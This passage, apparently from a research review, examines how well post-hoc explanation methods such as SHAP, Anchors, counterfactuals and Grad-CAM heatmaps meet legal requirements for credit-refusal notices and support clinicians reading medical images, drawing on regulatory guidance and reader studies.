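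| Shapley ranking: "Income and guarantor counted against you equally" | Met | Doubtful. It gives weights without the effect of a change | Partly met, for the same reason as the anchor |
| One counterfactual: "A higher income would have changed the result" | Missed, because it omits the guarantor | Doubtful, because it leaves out an equally good route | Doubtful, because it omits a main element |
| Both counterfactuals: "Either a sufficient income or a guarantor would have changed the result" | Met | Probably met | Partly met, since the system's role is missing |

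The entries for European law are predictions, because the Court left national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is adequate, and Article 86 has no case law yet.

The two counterfactuals do best here because the rule is so simple. A lender can list two ways to reverse a refusal, but if there were hundreds, it would have to select some, perhaps the changes that an applicant could realistically make. That would help the applicant, but it could leave out factors that the applicant can't change and that US law requires the lender to disclose, such as a past bankruptcy.

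### Tools that lenders use

SHAP is much better established in lending than Anchors. It produces a ranked list of factors, which is what a US refusal notice needs, and on an additive scorecard it reproduces the method lenders already used. Documented uses of Anchors in regulated decisions are rare. The loan and bail examples in the 2018 paper used models that the researchers had trained on public data, and applications such as the COVID-19 triage system are also research, so there is almost no record of how anchors fare when an applicant, a regulator or a court questions them.

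The best-known independent study of explanation tools for credit models was published in 2022 by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, with researchers at Stanford. It tested tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, on models of credit card default. Some tools could reliably identify features behind a refusal, even for complex models, but others could not, and no tool was best for every purpose. A lender may therefore be able to find a reliable tool by testing, but it can't assume that any tool it installs will give the right reasons. The study measured how well the tools described models in an experiment, so it can't show how accurate real lenders' notices are.

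Consumer advocates doubt that these explanations are accurate enough. Consumer Reports' *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use* (2025) describes widespread concern that notices from complex models are neither adequate nor specific. It recommends that states require lenders to disclose when such a model contributed to a decision and which factors led to a refusal. It argues that people who don't know the factors can't challenge an unjustified decision or work out how to get a better one.

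### Supervisors in 2025 and 2026

Bank supervisors want a bank to understand its own models so that it doesn't lose money or break the law by trusting a faulty one. In April 2026 the three main US banking regulators replaced the model risk guidance they had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026) and described its approach as risk-based.

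The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, so it covers boosted trees that score loan applications. However, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models among the documents that regulators rescinded. With the CFPB circulars also gone, lenders have less federal guidance written specifically for their situation than they had at the start of 2025.

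The CFPB updated its fair-lending review procedures on 23 July 2026, two days after the amended Regulation B took effect. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*, the procedures keep a module on model risks but no longer refer to disparate impact. An examiner can still ask whether a lender's model treats people differently because of race or sex. Under the CFPB's new reading of the Act, it is no longer enough to show that a neutral input puts one group at a disadvantage, unless the lender intended the input to stand in for a protected characteristic.

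This makes the accuracy of individual explanations more important in one respect. If a lender used postcodes to exclude a protected group, an explanation that attributed the postcode's influence to income could help hide the discrimination. The lender would also choose the explanation method.

States are becoming more active in this area. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors has released an AI framework for state examiners, and that Colorado has published draft regulations on automated decision-making technology. A national lender may therefore face several sets of expectations about explanations, even though the federal notice duty is unchanged.

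### Whether an approximation can state the actual reasons

Critics can argue that post-hoc explanations don't fit Regulation B, which requires the stated reasons to be the factors actually scored, because these explanations come from a procedure that did not do the scoring. Rudin's objection that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere is especially strong here, because the lender owes the duty to each applicant. If a method names the right factors in 95% of cases, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would still send 5,000 inaccurate notices. On this view, a lender that wants to be sure its reasons are accurate should use a model whose reasons it can read directly.

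Lenders can reply that the regulation does not require a full account of the calculation. They must name the principal factors but need not describe how any of them worked. The commentary permits various selection methods, even though two of them can rank the same applicant's reasons differently. An explanation can slightly misstate every factor's contribution and still name the right four factors. The withdrawn circular was compatible with this reading because it did not forbid approximations but required lenders to validate them.

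The disagreement is partly about two different kinds of error. SHAP often estimates Shapley values from samples, which introduces numerical error that a lender can reduce by taking more samples. The other kind arises when a method calculates its own quantity perfectly but the law requires something else. This happened with the bankrupt applicant whose anchor listed insufficient income, and more computation would not have corrected it.

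The lenders' reading of Regulation B is more convincing, provided they do the validation. Its text doesn't require the explanation to come from the same procedure as the decision. But lenders can't establish that a particular notice is right from an average accuracy figure supplied by the tool's vendor. Unlike the applicant, the lender can run the model, so it can check each notice before sending it. It could change the named factors to the values of a typical approved applicant, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes to approval.

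The lender would have to change the factors together. If the model required both income and a guarantor, an applicant with neither would still be refused after either change alone, even though both reasons were correct. The lender would also need to vary each factor separately across many applicants to confirm that the model uses it. These checks take a handful of extra model runs for each refusal, plus a larger test whenever the model changes. They would catch a postcode given as a reason when the model doesn't use it, and many omitted reasons, but not a step outside the model.

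An approximate explanation is less likely to meet the European standard. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company must explain the principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person contest the result. A list of the right factors can satisfy Regulation B and still fail this test if the applicant can't tell what would have changed the result. A lender operating in both the US and the EU would need to send a ranked list of factors and at least one tested counterfactual, and to record which parts of the decision a person made.

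## Heatmaps in medical imaging

A doctor who receives a heatmap can compare it with the scan, whereas a refused loan applicant has only the lender's account of the decision. If a network flags a chest X-ray for pneumonia and the heatmap marks a cloudy patch in the left lung, the doctor can examine that patch. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how heatmaps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. Developers also use heatmaps to persuade journal readers and regulators that a network has learned to recognise the disease.

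Researchers who explain medical imaging models often use Grad-CAM. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* reports that 47 of 127 studies in that field used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

Most of the evidence on heatmaps in medical imaging concerns whether they mark the location of disease. That is all a heatmap has to do to help a doctor find the disease, but one meant to explain the network's decision has to mark the parts of the image the network relied on.

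### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, so its maker generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some other decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Image-analysis software can't use this exemption, even if its outputs are well explained. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that FDA guidance also calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable.

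In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic when available. They do not ask for heatmaps specifically.

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to give users enough information to interpret the output, though this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for systems listed in Annex III, which omits most software for reading scans. Neither provision sets a standard for how faithfully a heatmap must reflect what drove the model's decision.

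Some commercial imaging products include heatmaps. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, for example, overlays one on the chest X-ray. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* describes a test of software for detecting air trapped around a lung. Six intensive-care doctors each recorded a diagnosis, looked at the software's heatmap and then recorded a final diagnosis. The heatmaps in such products may not come from Grad-CAM. If the maker trained the network on outlines of the disease, the coloured area is part of the prediction, not a post-hoc explanation.

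### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert's outline matches another's. The researchers converted each heatmap into an outline by keeping only its strongest values.

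Two measures compared the heatmaps with the correct outlines. Overlap is the area that both the heatmap's outline and the correct outline cover, divided by the area that either covers. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the correct outline, as in the pointing game. The comparison left out X-rays where the network had missed the finding, so wrong diagnoses did not count against the heatmaps.

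Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. It generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings, as expected from its coarse grid.

For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap with the first group of radiologists' outlines was more than twice that of the second group. The two groups must therefore have agreed poorly with each other, so the correct outline is uncertain for some findings.

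The heatmaps in this comparison came from an ensemble of 30 networks. When Saporta and colleagues used the best single network instead, overlap fell for all ten findings. A product that relies on one network may therefore locate disease less well than the ensemble did.

As a control, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the outlines from all the other patients in the training and validation data. This gives a fixed map of where the disease usually appears, with no information about the patient or the network. They also trained separate networks on the outlines to locate the disease directly.

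The score treats each pixel as a yes-or-no prediction of whether it lies in the correct area. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the correct area, and recall is the share of the correct area that the map marks. The score summarises both across different thresholds for marking a pixel, and a perfect map scores 1.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
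| Average outline from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by scoring whole regions, was the only one of the eight methods to beat the average outline. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the average outline for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia. A heatmap can therefore overlap reasonably well with pneumonia just because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the lungs. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease if the user wants its location. This is good advice, but it requires many expert outlines, which are expensive.

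Grad-CAM's scores vary greatly between studies. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, it had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, and its hottest point fell on the lesion 91% of the time. On the chest X-rays that Khadka and colleagues used to test DD-CAM, Grad-CAM's overlap was 6.0%. The disease, the type of scan and the threshold for drawing the outline can all change the score, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on another. The lesions that the maps missed in the lung CT study were typically very small or faint, which agrees with the X-ray results.

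Some researchers now report the score that an uninformative map would get. For 47 patients, *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares the share of the attribution that falls inside the lesion with the share of the image that the lesion occupies. This baseline is useful but easier to beat than Arun and colleagues' average outline, which also reflects where the disease usually appears.

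### What it means when a heatmap misses the lesion

The network that Saporta and colleagues used was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it would score the first higher about 97% of the time. But the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

A heatmap that misses a thin tube may be wrong, perhaps because its grid is too coarse, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else, such as signs that a seriously ill patient was lying in bed. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the heatmap method is at fault.

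Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is unlikely to be the cause, because the network was a DenseNet, where averaging does no harm at the last layer. The remaining possibilities are that the grid was too coarse or that the network used something else.

Arun and colleagues give an example of how a faithful heatmap can score badly when compared with a radiologist's outline. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a tube on the X-ray suggests the condition. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful heatmap would highlight it, but much of the tube may lie outside the area a radiologist would outline.

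A developer can separate the two explanations by covering parts of the scan and running the network again:

| Score after covering the lesion | Score after covering the marked area | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Barely changes | The network used the lesion, and the heatmap is wrong |
| Barely changes | Falls | The network used something else, and the heatmap found it |
| Falls | Falls | The network used both, and the heatmap is incomplete |
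| Barely changes | Barely changes | Either one may be enough, or the network used a third thing |

In the last case, covering both areas at once would show whether either alone was enough. These results are not conclusive, because they can depend on what fills the covered area, as in the breast MRI study. Still, such a test gives more information about the network than an overlap score does.

A heatmap can highlight the lesion and still be unfaithful to the model. In tests by Arun and colleagues, XRAI located disease best, but its maps changed too little when the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. SmoothGrad located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

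Grad-CAM passed this weight test on both datasets. So did guided backpropagation, although it had failed the original version of the test on ordinary photographs. *Signal or noise?*, which tested networks that read heart tracings, also found that guided backpropagation's maps never became fully unrelated to the originals. The definition of a pass may explain the difference. Arun and colleagues required the randomized network's map to differ from the original at least as much as two patients' maps differ from each other, which is easy for a method whose maps look much the same for every patient.

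### When a retrained network gives a different map

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice, from different random starting weights, and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-rays. They measured how alike the maps were with a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, and set 0.5 as the minimum acceptable score. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 for pneumothorax but passed for pneumonia. The results were the same when they compared networks of two different designs.

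The networks trained to locate disease were much more consistent, with scores of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. This is partly because both copies were trained on outlines showing where the disease was. The pneumothorax score is probably also inflated, because most of each output is blank and areas that are blank in both always match.

Other researchers have found similar variation. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* tested seven heatmap methods on photographs of the back of the eye, used to diagnose glaucoma. It compared networks of the same design trained on different portions of the data. The typical correlation between their maps was only 0 to 0.25 for two of the four designs, and higher for the other two. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, five training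 runs on chest X-rays differed only in their random starting weights, yet the overlap between the maps and the regions experts had marked varied substantially.

This variation doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, since the networks may rely on different parts of the scan. Arun and colleagues accept that nothing requires the maps to match, but consider some consistency desirable.

The variation makes it risky to read a heatmap as a fact about the patient. After a software update, the coloured patch on an old scan might move to another part of the lung, even though the scan and the diagnosis are the same. Changing the heatmap method can have a similar effect. *Development and validation of a deep learning model for detecting signs of tuberculosis on chest radiographs among US-bound immigrants and refugees* shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps of the same X-rays, which generally mark similar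 regions but occasionally differ in how large or severe the abnormality appears.

### Clinicians and a biased model

If heatmaps reveal what a network relies on, they should help clinicians notice when it relies on the wrong thing. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

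The clinicians first worked through two cases alone. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. In three of the six cases, the model was deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

| Shown to the clinician | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
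| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced clinicians' loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out some benefit from the heatmaps. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without the model.

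Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the model, so unfaithful heatmaps do not explain this result. A coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model is using the patient's age, and a clinician has to work that out while also making a diagnosis. Jabbour says that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

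The experiment showed each clinician only three biased predictions. Someone who used the same software every day might eventually notice that it kept highlighting bones, but might also stop looking closely at the heatmaps.

A smaller study used a model that was unintentionally weak. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a large public collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. It had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Forty radiographers and 54 students each assessed three examinations. They judged each image on its own, then with a Grad-CAM map, and later saw the network's diagnosis and confidence.

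The feedback improved accuracy except when the network was wrong or when students assessed images that showed an abnormality. The first exception matters more because a heatmap that helps only when the network is right does not protect against the network's mistakes. Participants trusted the network less by the end of the study, so they had noticed some of its unreliability, but this did not prevent the harm.

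### Reader studies that found a benefit

One of the most favourable results for Grad-CAM comes from the lung CT study. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or about 29 more images read correctly, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

However, the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time partly because they had already seen the same images. A fairer design would show half of the images with heatmaps first, or leave a long gap between readings and compare the results with those of a second reading without heatmaps.

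*Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* tested how well ten readers could identify a bright artery, which can indicate a clot, on brain scans. With the model's help, the average chance that a reader would rate a scan with the sign above one without it rose from 72% to 81%. Specialists improved from 71% to 83% and trainees from 73% to 80%. The model both assisted the diagnosis and highlighted regions of the scan, so the improvement is evidence for the software as a whole, but the comparison does not show how much the highlighting contributed.

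Separating the heatmap's effect from the prediction's requires a group that sees the prediction without the heatmap, as in the Michigan study. Adding heatmaps to the standard model's predictions in that study gained only 1.5 points, and the intervals of the two estimates overlap considerably.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of clinicians evaluating explanations. Heatmaps and other attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one study, heatmaps gave 35 neurosurgeons no significant benefit beyond that of the model's prediction. In several others, showing similar past cases or naming medical concepts was associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the system.

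The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the lung CT study would receive that rating. They also excluded 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

The gap between doctors' opinions of heatmaps and their decisions when using them is concerning. A heatmap that makes a doctor more comfortable with a prediction but no better at judging it may increase trust in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

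### Teaching, quality control and scanner marks

Even if much of this criticism is right, heatmaps could still be useful for teaching. A trainee who overlooks a faint clot may see it once software marks the area, and the brain scan study suggests that readers can recognise such signs when prompted. The map only needs to mark the right area for this purpose, whether or not the network used that area. But teachers who have expert outlines would do better to show those, and the students in Rainey and colleagues' study did not benefit on images with an abnormality.

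The case for using heatmaps in quality control is stronger, because developers can examine many of them before a network reaches patients. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. They judged that 93 focused completely or partly on the lungs or chest, but noticed that nine highlighted visible artefacts. The developers can investigate those nine scans, though the review doesn't establish that the artefacts influenced the predictions. The review also included only scans that the network had classified correctly, and misclassified scans would probably be more useful for finding faults.

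When a heatmap looks suspicious, for example because it highlights a possible artefact, a developer can alter the highlighted area and see whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports this test for one patient. The network was almost certain that the scan showed a tumour, but its confidence fell by 0.651 when the researchers covered the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Such a large fall is good evidence that the area mattered, though covering an equally large area elsewhere would be a useful control.

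In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee used heatmaps to find a possible shortcut in networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. The heatmaps, which came from a gradient-based method other than Grad-CAM, often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The positive and negative examples came from different collections of X-rays, and the markers looked different in each collection. The researchers confirmed that the networks used the markers by swapping them between positive and negative X-rays, which shifted the networks' scores. The networks also performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

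In this case the researchers used the heatmaps to choose which part of the image to alter, and the experiment proved that the network relied on that part. A marker is also easy to recognise as a shortcut because it is small, confined to one spot and plainly unrelated to the lungs. The age bias of the model in the Michigan study was harder to detect because bone density shows across the whole X-ray and looks like ordinary anatomy. In controlled tests with shortcuts that people did not suspect, heatmaps were unreliable even for hospital tags, so a developer who finds no suspicious heatmaps still needs to test the network on scans from other hospitals.
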